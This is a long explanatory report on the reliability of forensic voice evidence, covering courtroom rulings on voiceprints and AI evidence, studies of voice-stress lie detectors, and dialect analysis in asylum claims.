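Voiceprint cases had helped to shape this standard. When the Supreme Court told judges to consider error rates, it cited *United States v. Williams* and *Smith*, which had both admitted voiceprints. In *Admissibility Of Spectrograms (Voice Prints)*, an entry in a manual for government lawyers, the Department of Justice wrote that most courts had admitted the technique and that *Daubert* made the contrary ruling in *Addison* questionable.

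Courts applying *Daubert* disagreed at first. Alaska's highest court allowed voiceprint evidence in 1999, but a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2000. In *United States v. Angleton* (2003), a defendant tried to introduce a voiceprint comparison in his own favour. The judge excluded it after a long hearing that covered more than 30 years of research, finding that the error rate was unknown and could vary considerably with the conditions, and that scientists did not widely accept the method. A professional body had stopped certifying examiners, and the expert had not followed all of the published standards.

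Earlier judges had known about many of the same criticisms and had left them to the jury, but in 2003 the judge in *Angleton* thought they bore on whether the method was valid. State courts in Louisiana, Michigan and Vermont also excluded voiceprints over the next six years. In 2017, Morrison and Thompson wrote that they knew of no reported case since *Angleton* in which the technique had survived a *Daubert* challenge.

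Morrison and Thompson are less confident about some of the other *Daubert* factors. The Michigan State study was peer reviewed and still became the main support for voiceprints in court, and they warn that supporters of a method can found a journal and review each other's papers. Courts have also accepted "standards" from almost any organisation, including associations of voiceprint examiners. Examiners who follow the same written procedure could all be making the same mistakes.

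In *United States v. Ahmed* (2015), a terrorism prosecution in New York, the court held an extensive hearing on automatic speaker comparison, but the defendants then reached a plea agreement, so the judge never ruled. The prosecution's expert had combined software with listening and phonetic measurements. Morrison and Thompson criticized the expert's work, though Morrison had advised one defendant's lawyers.

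### England and *R v Slade*

England's criminal courts have a similar standard on paper. Morrison and Thompson trace the courts' practice directions on expert evidence to *Daubert* and to Rule 702, the US federal rule on expert witnesses. In *R v Slade* (2015), the Court of Appeal declined to admit evidence from automatic speaker comparison but did not rule out such evidence in general, so a better-supported analysis could be admitted in another case.

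Caution about the software was understandable, since systems of that period performed much worse than current ones. But the ruling left British courts relying on auditory-acoustic analysis, for which there was even less published evidence of accuracy. A court that examines a new method closely while continuing to admit an old one can end up favouring the old one because nobody has measured its errors. American courts seem to have been stricter with experts who rely on listening alone. Morrison and Thompson found no published ruling that admitted such experts' evidence under *Daubert*. The phonetician Harry Hollien claimed that such methods had satisfied *Daubert* in more than 150 cases, but did not supply references when Morrison and Thompson asked for them.

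### What PCAST wanted from error-rate studies

Under *Daubert*, judges should consider error rates, but the ruling does not define a good study of them. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised the White House, tried to provide a definition in September 2016. Its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, covered comparisons of fingerprints, firearms, bite marks and other evidence, but not voices. Its requirements can easily be applied to voice comparison too.

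For methods that depend on an examiner's judgement, PCAST wanted "black-box" studies, in which many examiners judge samples with known answers and researchers score only the answers. The samples had to resemble casework. Researchers had to fix the design in advance, people with no stake in the result had to run or oversee the study, and more than one group had to get similar results. PCAST also wanted courts to hear the upper end of the plausible range for the false positive rate. For example, if examiners make no false identifications in 100 different-speaker comparisons, their true rate could still be as high as about 3%. PCAST calculated these rates from definite conclusions only, so that examiners could not improve them by answering "inconclusive".

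None of the main voice studies meets all of these requirements. The Michigan State study used newly trained examiners, the FBI's survey lacked known answers, and the developers of E3FS3 ran its tests themselves.

The Department of Justice declined to adopt PCAST's recommendations on admissibility. In a 2021 statement, it objected that a study need not satisfy every item on a fixed list, and that black-box studies are not the only way to establish error rates. The objection has some merit, since a study with one weakness can still be informative. But it doesn't justify using a method that no good study has tested, and the department has an interest in a looser standard because it employs forensic examiners and prosecutors.

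Morrison and other forensic scientists objected instead that PCAST assumed examiners declare a match or a non-match, so its error rates don't suit a system that reports likelihood ratios. Morrison and Thompson still broadly agreed with PCAST's insistence on testing.

### The 2023 amendment to Rule 702

Even before an amendment took effect in December 2023, Rule 702 required expert testimony to rest on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), chair of the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence, writes that many courts nevertheless treated these requirements as questions for the jury. The amendment therefore specified that the side offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement. The expert's opinion must also reflect a reliable application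 of the method to the case.

The amendment makes it harder for a federal judge to admit a disputed method and let the jury decide whether to trust it, as the judges in the voiceprint cases did. But it sets no standard for how much testing is enough, so a judge who thinks a study on clean recordings is good evidence about a noisy call can still admit the expert.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 governs expert witnesses, so it may not apply when no expert testifies. Furman gives the example of facial recognition results presented by someone who ran the system without knowing how it works. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no evidence rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit.

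In August 2025, the committee published a draft rule to close this gap, reproduced in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. The draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". Under the draft, a court could admit such evidence "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702(a)-(d)", but "the output of simple scientific instruments" was exempt.

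After the public comments, the committee rewrote the draft in May 2026. The new version covers products of artificial intelligence instead of all machine-generated evidence. The party offering the evidence would have to establish that it:

- will help the judge or jury
- is based on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of them to the case

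That party would ordinarily have to call an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence". In exceptional circumstances, a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would also be entitled to reasonable notice.

The accompanying note is closer to forensic voice science than anything in *Frye*. It suggests that courts ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. An expert could still use validation studies to show that a system nobody can explain has a low error rate, which would matter for systems that rely on speaker embeddings.

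Supporters of the rule argue that the problem already exists. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some critics, including the Washington Legal Foundation in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), feared that the rule would invite more of it. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth seems right about admissibility, because a rule that adds requirements can't make evidence easier to admit. The rule might still prompt more lawyers to try presenting AI evidence without an expert, but the revised draft's presumption in favour of an expert should reduce that risk.

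The American Bar Association argued that the rule was redundant because existing rules on experts already handle sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). That argument doesn't address witnesses who aren't experts. Others doubted that the problem was common enough to need a rule. One contributor to the U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) searched the case law and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. But speaker comparison and facial recognition aren't generative AI, and unchallenged evidence may leave no published ruling.

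Bellin looks to the hearsay rule instead. That rule restricts second-hand statements, partly because nobody can cross-examine the person who made them. The committee thinks the rule probably doesn't apply to AI, since cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay and nobody can cross-examine a program.

Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2026 the committee chose not to send the revised draft out for comment and planned to consult technical experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing"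 the judiciary's AI project.

The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve, because only 15 judges in a survey reported dealing with them. Under this draft, a party who calls a recording fake would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic. The first requirement would stop lawyers from calling every recording a deepfake, but the Czech cloning study suggests that it could be hard to meet when the recording is a good voice clone, and many defendants could not afford an examiner.

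### How well exclusion worked

Courts that excluded voiceprints kept some weak evidence from juries. *King* may also have encouraged better research, because it rejected the method on the existing evidence and left room for new studies. It did not prompt the Michigan State study, which began in the same year.

Court exclusion contributed less to the decline of voiceprints than *Angleton* might suggest. The National Research Council's 1979 report probably did more to reduce their use than any single ruling. Morrison and Thompson report that the FBI stopped using voiceprints in court after the review, and that reported cases gradually declined. By 2003, the judge in *Angleton* noted how few practitioners were left.

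Because of precedent, courts kept admitting the method for longer than the science justified. *Smith* was decided a decade after the 1979 report, and the court sided with other appeals courts that had ruled in the 1970s. Once several courts have admitted a method, a lawyer can cite those rulings instead of new tests. Although the method has fallen out of use, Yang and colleagues point out that a federal identity-fraud statute still lists a "voice print" as an example of "unique biometric data".

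When a court excludes a voice expert, jurors can still compare the voices themselves. In *United States v. Arce-Lopez* (2013), a federal court in Puerto Rico excluded an expert because it found jurors "perfectly well-equipped" to compare the recordings with the voices they heard in court. Experiments with lay listeners suggest that jurors are less capable of this than the court assumed.

### Voice comparisons that never reach a judge

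A judge can only examine evidence that someone brings to court. The FBI kept using voiceprints to guide investigations until 2011, more than 30 years after the critical report, and then switched to automatic systems for the same purpose. A wrong match during an investigation can lead investigators to suspect an innocent person without ever becoming evidence. The federal rules of evidence mostly don't apply to grand juries or to applications for search warrants, and a guilty plea can end a case before anyone rules on the method, as happened in *Ahmed*.

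In July 2026 LEO Technologies, a Texas company, launched Verus Voice AI, which identifies speakers on prisoners' phone calls. Its stated purpose, according to *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* (Stan, 2026), is to catch prisoners who make calls with someone else's personal identification number. On its product page, the company also invites agencies to upload any voice sample and search all conversations for matches, and offers to identify people "even when they don't want to be identified".

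Checking an identification number means comparing a caller with one enrolled prisoner, while searching an archive means comparing one voice with a huge number of others, which gives even a very accurate system many chances to be wrong. Suppose an agency searches 100,000 calls, and the person it wants speaks on 20 of them. If the software finds all 20 but also wrongly matches one in every 1,000 of the other calls, it will return about 120 matches, and about 100 of them will be the wrong person.

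In its press release, LEO promises "built-in safeguards" and review by qualified staff before anyone acts on a match. These promises, and the product page's claims about searching, are not evidence of accuracy. They include no false-match rate, description of test recordings or results for callers who disguise their voices, so an agency cannot use them to estimate how many matches will be wrong. Human review may not help much, because a reviewer who listens to a flagged call already knows what the software concluded.

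A prison can punish a prisoner or open an investigation based on a voice match without a *Daubert* hearing. If the investigation turns up other evidence, prosecutors can build their case on that and leave out the voice match. The people on the other end of the line may never learn that the software identified them.

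## Detecting lies and stress from the voice, 1970s to 2010s

Police have also bought software that is supposed to tell from a person's voice whether they are lying. *Charlatanry in forensic speech science* (Eriksson and Lacerda, 2007) traces the earliest of these products, the Psychological Stress Evaluator, to a company that three former police officers formed in the early 1970s. A rival company, the National Institute for Truth Verification (NITV), introduced the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA) in 1988. By 2006 NITV claimed more than 1,400 US law-enforcement agencies as users, according to *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* (Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues, 2007). Each agency paid at least $9,995 for a laptop with the software, plus $1,440 to train an examiner.

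Voice stress analysis looks for "microtremor", a tiny muscle vibration at about 10 Hz that supposedly fades under stress. The Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA) draws a chart of a short answer, often just "yes" or "no". Examiners read a pointed shape as relaxed and a flat-topped one as stressed.

Layered voice analysis (LVA) is a newer product from the Israeli company Nemesysco, which says it can detect deception separately from stress, along with anxiety, concentration, attraction and many other states. Its training materials refer to "8000 mathematical algorithms" applied to "129 voice frequencies". In *Stress and Deception in Speech* (2009), Harnsberger, Hollien and colleagues found these descriptions too vague to show what the software measures.

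### From a lie to a reading

For voice stress analysis to work, lying has to cause stress, the stress has to change the voice, and the device has to detect that change. Similarly, LVA requires that lying affect the speaker's state of mind and that this state of mind affect the sound of the voice.

Lying often causes stress, but some people feel little fear of being caught, and certain drugs can dull that fear. Innocent suspects also have many reasons to be stressed. Even a perfect stress detector would therefore be a poor lie detector unless it could rule out other causes of stress, and Eriksson and Lacerda know of no method that can.

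Mental effort might be a better clue to lying. *Vocal Analysis Software for Security Screening* describes a prediction that liars will take longer to answer and say "um" more often, because lying is harder than telling the truth. Neither product makes good use of these signs. CVSA examiners typically judge single syllables, and LVA's US distributor advised researchers to cut the "ums" and "ahs" before analysis.

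Stress can change the voice, but the evidence for microtremor in speech is very weak. Vendors usually cite the physiologist Lippold, who studied tremor in the muscles of the arms, legs and fingers. Eriksson and Lacerda searched three decades of his group's papers and found nothing that pointed towards lie detection. They found only one direct test on the larynx, a 1981 study that used wire electrodes in the muscles of one young man. His biceps showed a clear peak at 9 Hz, but his larynx muscles showed none while he held a vowel.

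One man is a tiny sample, and tremor might exist in the larynx at other frequencies. But timing is also a problem, because one cycle of a 10 Hz tremor lasts a tenth of a second, longer than most individual speech sounds, and the larynx muscles constantly adjust during speech.

At least one device didn't measure microtremor. In a 2002 test that Eriksson and Lacerda describe, engineers gave an analyser called the Diogenes Lantern synthetic tones whose pitch wavered at rates from 1 to 25 times a second. The readings hardly changed. The engineers found that the device was measuring changes in energy between 20 and 40 Hz, well above the range its makers advertised.

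### Laboratory tests with measured stress

A device could still work for reasons its makers had misunderstood, so it needs testing as a whole on people known to be lying or telling the truth. In *Evaluation of the NITV CVSA2*, Hollien, Harnsberger and colleagues (2008) tested the CVSA this way at the University of Florida. They then tested LVA with the same speakers.

The researchers recruited people with strong views on subjects such as religion or gun control. They produced stressful lies by having the speakers argue against their own beliefs while thinking that their peers would hear. They produced stress without lying by threatening the speakers with electric shocks, set at the highest level each person could tolerate, while they read statements they agreed with. The speakers told some lies under both pressures, and also recorded truths and lies while calm. The researchers could therefore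 test for stress and deception separately.

The researchers checked that speakers were stressed by measuring their pulse and skin conductance and asking about their anxiety. Of 78 volunteers, they kept 48 who finished the sessions and showed a large enough change. Stress rose by 141% on average. Both papers report that it more than doubled in all 48, but the CVSA paper also lists individual rises as low as 45%, so a few speakers may have been less stressed than intended.

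Each passage contained a neutral sentence that gave no clue to the topic. The examiners received only that sentence, or a single syllable from it for the CVSA, and didn't know which recordings were lies. Each product had two teams of examiners, one made up of two Florida researchers who had the vendor's training and the other of experienced operators supplied by the vendor's side.

| Product and examiners | Lies flagged | Truths flagged | High-stress lies flagged | Low-stress truths flagged |
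|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSA, university | 58% | 55% | 64% | 62% |
| CVSA, vendor | 63% | 61% | 65% | 70% |
| LVA, university | 47% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| LVA, vendor | 47% | 55% | 52% | 40% |

The last two columns compare high-stress lies with calm truths, which should have been the easiest recordings to tell apart. NITV's own operators flagged 65% of the high-stress lies, but they also flagged 70% of the calm truths. The LVA vendor's team had the best result and was 1.3 times as likely to call a high-stress lie "deceptive" as it was a calm truth. Across all the recordings, though, the same team flagged truths more often than lies.

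The devices didn't detect stress either. Among truthful recordings, NITV's operators flagged 61% of the stressed ones and 70% of the calm ones, and the LVA vendor's team flagged 56% and 65%, respectively. The inference from voice to stress to lying therefore failed at its first step, before anyone had to separate the stress of lying from other kinds.

Defenders of the devices could argue that a university can't frighten people as much as a police interrogation can. Hollien and colleagues reply that if the stress had been too weak to detect, the devices should have flagged very few recordings of any kind. This is a good reply, because the devices flagged 40% to 70% of the calm truths.

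The team also tried the CVSA on recordings of military trainees who lied under interrogation during a survival course. Their heart rates were typically between 140 and 170 beats per minute when they lied, against about 50 at rest. NITV's operators flagged 19% of the lies and 45% of the truths. The test had only 56 one-word answers, and some of the truths came from laboratory staff, so it doesn't show that the CVSA generally flags truths more often than lies. But it gives no sign that the CVSA detects lies better when speakers are under greater stress.

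### The jail study

Damphousse and colleagues studied people who decided for themselves whether to lie, unlike the Florida speakers, who lied because researchers told them to. In early 2006, in a study funded by the US National Institute of Justice, they interviewed recently arrested men in the Oklahoma County jail. They asked about marijuana use in the past 30 days and about cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine and PCP use in the past 72 hours, then checked the answers against urine samples from 319 men.

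The team used CVSA for the first half of the study and LVA for the second. Both vendors trained the interviewers and approved the questions. Two months after the interviews ended, the interviewers began judging the software's output without knowing the urine results. Trainers from each vendor judged it separately.

| Product and who read the output | Deceptive answers flagged | Truthful answers flagged |
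|---|---|---|
| CVSA, interviewers | 10% | 10% |
| CVSA, vendor's expert | 19% | 27% |
| LVA, interviewers | 15% | 5% |
| LVA, vendor's experts | 4% | 7% |

The first figure for the CVSA comes from adding up the results for each drug, in which it detected 7 of 72 deceptive answers. A summary table in the study lists 16 of 81 (20%), which doesn't match the drug-by-drug results and would still leave four out of five deceptive answers undetected.

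The National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008) reported that the software caught 15% of lies. That figure is the average of the rates for the five drugs, so the five deceptive answers about opiates count as much as the 51 about marijuana. Counting every deceptive answer equally gives 17 of 138, or 12%.

The interviewers using LVA got the most favourable results in any of these tests, flagging deceptive answers three times as often as truthful ones. Damphousse and colleagues' conclusion that both programs performed no better than chance slightly oversimplifies this result. But the vendor's experts, judging the same output, flagged a smaller share of the deceptive answers than of the truthful ones. The interviewers may have been lucky, or may have picked up cues while listening to the recordings to prepare them for analysis.

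The CVSA's expert declined to judge about half the charts because the sound was distorted, but still flagged truthful answers more often than deceptive ones.

The results look much better when measured by overall accuracy. The interviewers' LVA verdicts were 87% correct, but about 91% of the answers were truthful, so calling every answer truthful would have scored higher.

Even urine tests were imperfect ground truth. Of the 51 marijuana answers the team counted as deceptive, 34 came from men who admitted using the drug but tested negative. They may have misremembered when they last used it. Leaving them out makes little difference. The interviewers flagged 7 of the remaining 53 deceptive answers with the CVSA and 8 of 51 with LVA. The laboratory also skipped the more accurate follow-up to its screening test to save money.

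LVA's distributor objected to the study after the data were collected. It said the interviewers had asked questions too quickly, that answering in full sentences was unnatural, and that the men faced no real consequences for lying. The last objection is partly reasonable, because the researchers had promised that the interviews couldn't be used against the men. But the distributor's trainer had approved the procedure beforehand, writing "It should work!", and the distributor itself had asked for conversational answers instead of "yes" or "no". Damphousse and colleagues recommended another test with a different procedure, although they thought the distributor's new requirements would make LVA almost untestable in a study like theirs.

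The researchers also found that fewer men lied than they had expected. Among those who tested positive for at least one drug, 14% denied using any, compared with 40% in a 2003 survey in which interviewers used no voice software. Psychologists call this the "bogus pipeline" effect, in which people answer more honestly if they think someone can check.

The effect is plausible, but the study doesn't establish its size. The researchers didn't randomly assign men to interviews with or without the software, and the two surveys differed in length, location and year. The gap was also much larger for marijuana, where 11% of users lied with the software and 33% without it, than for cocaine, where the figures were 46% and 52%.

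### The patent behind layered voice analysis

Eriksson and Lacerda, two Swedish professors of phonetics, thought researchers should have asked how these products worked before testing their performance. They read LVA's patent, which includes about 500 lines of program code, and found that the basic operations were simple.

A computer stores sound as a series of numbers, called samples, that record the height of the sound wave at successive moments. The program in the patent looks for two patterns in them. A "thorn" is three consecutive samples with the middle one higher or lower than both its neighbours. A "plateau" is a short run of nearly level samples. The program counts these patterns in a person's ordinary speech and in the speech under test, then compares the counts.

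It then translates the measurements into psychological terms. The average number of thorns becomes "emotional stress", the average number of plateaus becomes "cognitive stress", and the average length of the plateaus becomes the "thinking level". For one combined score, according to the patent, values between 60 and 130 may indicate truthfulness, values between 50 and 60 sarcasm or humour, and values above 170 untruthfulness. Eriksson and Lacerda found no justification for any of these links.

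Researchers simulated the program to show how arbitrary its labels were. When they ran the simulation on an interview with a Swedish politician, it reported "untruthfulness" and "low stress". After they changed which measurement went with which label, the same recording produced "truthfulness" and "high stress". Both results sounded plausible, much as a horoscope does.

They also objected that the counts depend on how a computer digitises the sound, including how many samples it takes per second, and called the measurements little more than statistics about digitisation artefacts. This is probably too strong, because a sound with more high-frequency energy will tend to have more thorns, so the counts could carry some information about a voice. A more serious problem is that no evidence connects the counts to lying.

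Their analysis is also limited because they simulated the patent and never ran the product. They argue that the product works the same way, because the company's documents cite the patent and its technical correspondence with the Florida researchers matched the code. But a method can work even if nobody can explain why, as speaker embeddings do. The patent helps explain LVA's poor results, but the tests are stronger evidence that LVA fails.

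### The manufacturer's complaint

Nemesysco and its founder, Amir Liberman, complained that the article was highly defamatory and contained many inaccuracies, and that nobody had given them a chance to comment before publication. The article had called the products charlatanry and discussed Liberman's lack of a degree, which has no bearing on whether the software works.

The publisher, Equinox, took Eriksson and Lacerda's article off its website. The Local (2009), a news site, reported that Equinox had given in to a demand from Nemesysco to withdraw it. In a note of December 2008, which now appears above the article's abstract, Equinox accepted that the journal should have invited Nemesysco to comment and promised to publish a letter with the company's objections. In the note, Equinox passed on the complaint about inaccuracies but didn't identify any or retract the findings.

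The company had a fair complaint about not being consulted, but a published reply would have dealt with that without removing the article. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Lies, libel and layered voice analysis* (2009) argued that the law has to balance protecting reputations against the need for criticism. Removing the article made it harder for police forces and insurers to find a detailed criticism of something they might buy. After the removal, Lacerda again described the analysis as crude and arbitrary in *A critical phonetic perspective on truth verification by advanced voice analysis technology*.

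### The British benefit trials

During this dispute, the British government was testing Nemesysco's software, which it called "voice risk analysis", on people who claimed help with their rent and local taxes. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) started the pilots in late 2007 and extended them into a larger trial that ran until the end of 2009.

In the last round, 24 local authorities took part and 23 reported results, according to a news report quoted in Rightsnet's *Lie detectors abandoned*. The department concluded that the evidence was "not compelling enough to recommend the use of VRA within DWP". The Irish Times' *UK drops lie detector plans for welfare cheats* reports that the government then dropped its plans, after spending £2.16 million on the trials.

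This verdict is milder than Eriksson and Lacerda's because it means only that the trials did not justify using the software. The department also commissioned Adams, Oldfield and colleagues to interview staff and claimants for *Voice Risk Analysis Pilots*. Interviews can show whether people find a test fair or useful, but not whether it catches fraud. To measure that, councils would need to investigate "low risk" claims as thoroughly as "high risk" ones, using investigators who don't know how the software rated each claim.

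### Why confessions and savings don't show accuracy

The vendors' strongest reply to these tests is that their products work in practice, and Eriksson and Lacerda collected several examples of this claim. NITV described suspects who confessed after seeing their charts, and one police investigator reported a 97% success rate when he compared test results with confessions. The insurer Admiral said customers had withdrawn a quarter of vehicle-theft claims since it began analysing callers' voices. Halifax Bank of Scotland's insurance arm said the software had given a high-risk rating to 44% of the claims it assessed, and that claimants had withdrawn half of those.

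Eriksson and Lacerda don't dispute that the products can save money or produce confessions. But a device that flags people at random could do the same, as long as people believe it works.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and its software flags half of all claims at random, 50 false and 450 honest. When investigators press the flagged claimants, 30 of the 50 dishonest ones withdraw, and so do 20 of the 450 honest ones, who would rather give up than argue. The insurer sees 50 withdrawals and may count them all as fraud prevented. It has saved money, but its software identifies false claims no better than chance, 20 honest customers have lost their payouts, and the 50 unflagged false claims have gone through.

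As with voiceprints, confessions are a weak check on accuracy because the result itself can prompt them. Cases without a confession tend to be left out of the count, which hides false alarms. Some confessions may also be false. Damphousse and colleagues mention suspects who trusted the software so much that they decided they must have committed the crime and forgotten it.

An insurer could measure deterrence and accuracy separately. To measure deterrence, it could warn a random group of callers about the software and compare their claims with those of callers who got no warning. To measure accuracy, it could give investigators real scores for half of the warned callers and random scores for the rest, then check every claim independently. If the real scores identified false claims no better than the random ones, any benefit would come from the warning alone, and the insurer could keep giving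 it without using the software.

Even then, the insurer would be deceiving its customers by claiming it could detect lies when it couldn't. The deterrent might also wear off once people found out.

The deterrent effect of a voice test does not justify using its results to decide whom to believe. Criminal Legal News' *Guilty Voice* describes how California prison officials tested a prisoner named Whitall with the CVSA after he filed a grievance. The examiner saw signs of deceit in his voice, and the officials dismissed the grievance.

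## Estimating a speaker's origin, age and body, 1998 to 2026

Unlike lying, a person's age, sex and regional background leave audible traces in the voice. Phoneticians use these traces to describe an unknown speaker from a recording, a task called speaker profiling. Police usually ask for a profile early in an investigation, when they have a voice but no suspect. In a kidnapping, the caller's voice may be the only lead. The phonetician listens for the speaker's sex, rough age, regional accent and social background, and any unusual features, such as a speech defect.

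A profile narrows a search but doesn't identify anyone. Suppose a caller is a man aged 30 to 50 with the accent of a city of 300,000 people. Perhaps 40,000 local men fit that description, as do others who have moved away. Detectives can use the profile to decide where to look first, and once they have a suspect, they can use voice comparison or other evidence.

A profile is riskier when it is used to rule people out. Robson and McDougall note that John Humble's identification in the Yorkshire Ripper case confirmed the accent profile. But detectives had also used the accent to rule out suspects, including the real killer, Peter Sutcliffe, who came from Yorkshire.

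Investigators can rarely check a profile against evidence as clear as Humble's DNA, and researchers have published little about how often profiles are right. One British laboratory handled only 5 to 20 profiling cases a year from the late 1980s. The lack of accuracy data matters less when a profile only suggests where to look. But governments use the same kind of inference in asylum cases to help decide whether to believe an applicant.

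### Language analysis in asylum cases

Many asylum seekers arrive without a passport, and their asylum claims may depend on where they come from. Officials record an interview, often by telephone, and an analyst listens for pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary that distinguish the claimed region from other places. The analyst reports how well the speech fits the claimed origin. Specialists call this language analysis for the determination of origin.

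Germany has commissioned reports on speakers' origins since 1998, typically based on interviews of about 30 minutes. *Einsatz von Spracherkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (Bundesregierung, 2018), a government answer to members of parliament, gives results for two years. Of the 702 reports ordered in 2016, 324 confirmed the stated country and 378 could not confirm it with certainty. Of those ordered in 2017, 256 confirmed it and 198 could not do so with certainty.

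These figures are weak evidence about accuracy. Officials order a report when they already have doubts, so we should expect a high share of unconfirmed claims, and nobody knows where most of the applicants really came from. The asylum office also kept no statistics on what officials decided after an unfavourable report.

In *Identifying the asylum speaker*, Maryns (2004) examined a translation test and a language analysis from the Belgian asylum system, and questioned whether such analyses were valid given the methods and resources available. The same year, the Language and National Origin Group, an international group of linguists, published advice for governments in its *Guidelines for the Use of Language Analysis* (2004), which the British Association of Applied Linguistics later endorsed.

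The guidelines state that language analysis can't establish nationality, which is a legal status with no necessary connection to speech. The analysis can sometimes support a conclusion about where someone was socialised, meaning where they learned to be a member of a local society. The group wanted qualified linguists expert in the language concerned to make these judgements, and stressed that a native speaker's knowledge is not the same as a linguist's.

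### Dialect, upbringing and nationality

An asylum case can involve at least three propositions: that a person speaks a certain dialect, that they grew up in a certain place, and that they are a national of a certain country. A recording bears most directly on dialect, but refugee law mainly concerns nationality, or former habitual residence if the person is stateless.

Inferring citizenship from speech can go wrong at each step. A child who grows up in exile may learn the parents' dialect, the local one or a mixture. Years of travel may change a person's speech, and people often adapt how they speak to an interviewer or interpreter. Even if an analyst correctly works out where someone grew up, that person may never have had citizenship there.

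Dialect areas also cross borders. Levantine Arabic, for example, is spoken in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories. Suppose a test labels 90% of Syrian applicants, 90% of Lebanese applicants and 1% of Algerian applicants as Levantine. A Levantine result then has a likelihood ratio of 90 for Syrian rather than Algerian origin. For Syrian rather than Lebanese origin the ratio is 1, so the result can't help distinguish the two, although the test is equally good at recognising the dialect in both cases.

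### Linguists or native speakers

Not all governments followed the advice about who should do the work. Some agencies employ native speakers without linguistics degrees, usually under a linguist's supervision. Defenders of this practice argue that someone who grew up with a dialect hears details that an outsider misses. Critics reply that untrained speakers may rely on stereotypes, overlook variation within their own country and struggle to explain their judgements.

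Paul Foulkes and Kim Wilson tested this in a 2011 experiment on recognising Ghanaian English. They compared four groups of listeners: professional language analysts, academic phoneticians, linguistics students, and native speakers of Ghanaian English with no linguistic training. The untrained native speakers did best.

This is evidence against the view that a linguistics degree is enough, and weaker evidence against the guidelines, which call for expertise in the particular language as well as in linguistics. Listeners who can recognise an accent may still be unable to write a report that another expert could check, and an experiment on recognition doesn't test how they would deal with an applicant who is faking an accent.

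In 2010, Tina Cambier-Langeveld, who worked on language analysis for the Dutch immigration service, examined a small set of real cases in which the applicant's origin later became known. Supervised native speakers had done better than the independent linguists who had challenged their reports. Such cases may be unusual, though, and her employer had a stake in the result.

An analyst with a degree or a native accent can still judge poorly. An agency could learn more about how well its analysts judge by testing all of them on recordings of people whose background it knows, including people from just across the border and people who have lived in several countries.

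### The UK Supreme Court's ruling

Britain bought many of its reports from Sprakab, a Swedish company whose analysts remained anonymous. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v MN and KY* (2014), two applicants said they came from Somalia, but Sprakab's reports linked their speech to Kenya. In an earlier case, an immigration tribunal had advised giving the company's reports considerable weight. Scotland's Court of Session ruled for the applicants, and the UK Supreme Court dismissed the government's appeal.

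The Supreme Court held that judges had to examine the reasoning and expertise behind each Sprakab report, and that the earlier tribunal should not have given general advice on how much weight the reports deserved. It did not ban the reports or reject them merely because the analysts were anonymous. It did criticise the analysts for commenting on how well applicants knew their supposed home areas, because the reports hadn't shown that the analysts were qualified to do so.

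This resembles Morrison and Thompson's view that a court shouldn't approve a forensic method for all future cases, and protects applicants from a report that goes beyond its author's expertise. But a judge can find a report clear and well reasoned without knowing how often its author is wrong.

### Germany's dialect software

Since 2017, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has also used software, now called the Dialect Identification Assistance System (DIAS). According to Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026), Germany is the only country that actively uses such technology. The office uses it for people over 14 whose identity documents are missing or doubtful.

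The applicant describes a picture over the telephone for two or three minutes. The software compares the recording with models of dialects. It uses i-vectors (numerical summaries also used in older voice-comparison systems), the distribution of speech sounds, and syntax. It gives a percentage for each dialect, such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi.

At first the software covered Egyptian, Iraqi, Levantine and Gulf Arabic, according to the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Akzenterkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2017). The office later added Maghrebi Arabic, and in July 2022 it added Dari, Persian and Pashto. It stopped using the software for Pashto in April 2023.

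In August 2022, the German government's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* listed 6,680 training recordings for Levantine Arabic but only 1,158 for Iraqi Arabic and 614 for Dari.

The German government (Bundesregierung) has published several accuracy figures. Those for 2018 and 2023 come from its *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2018) and *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*.

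| Date of answer | Published accuracy |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | Error rate of about 20% |
| December 2018 | About 85% correct on average, over 90% for Levantine |
| August 2022 | Arabic: about 80% correct from 2017 to 2020, then about 85%. Dari and Persian: 73%. Pashto: 78% |
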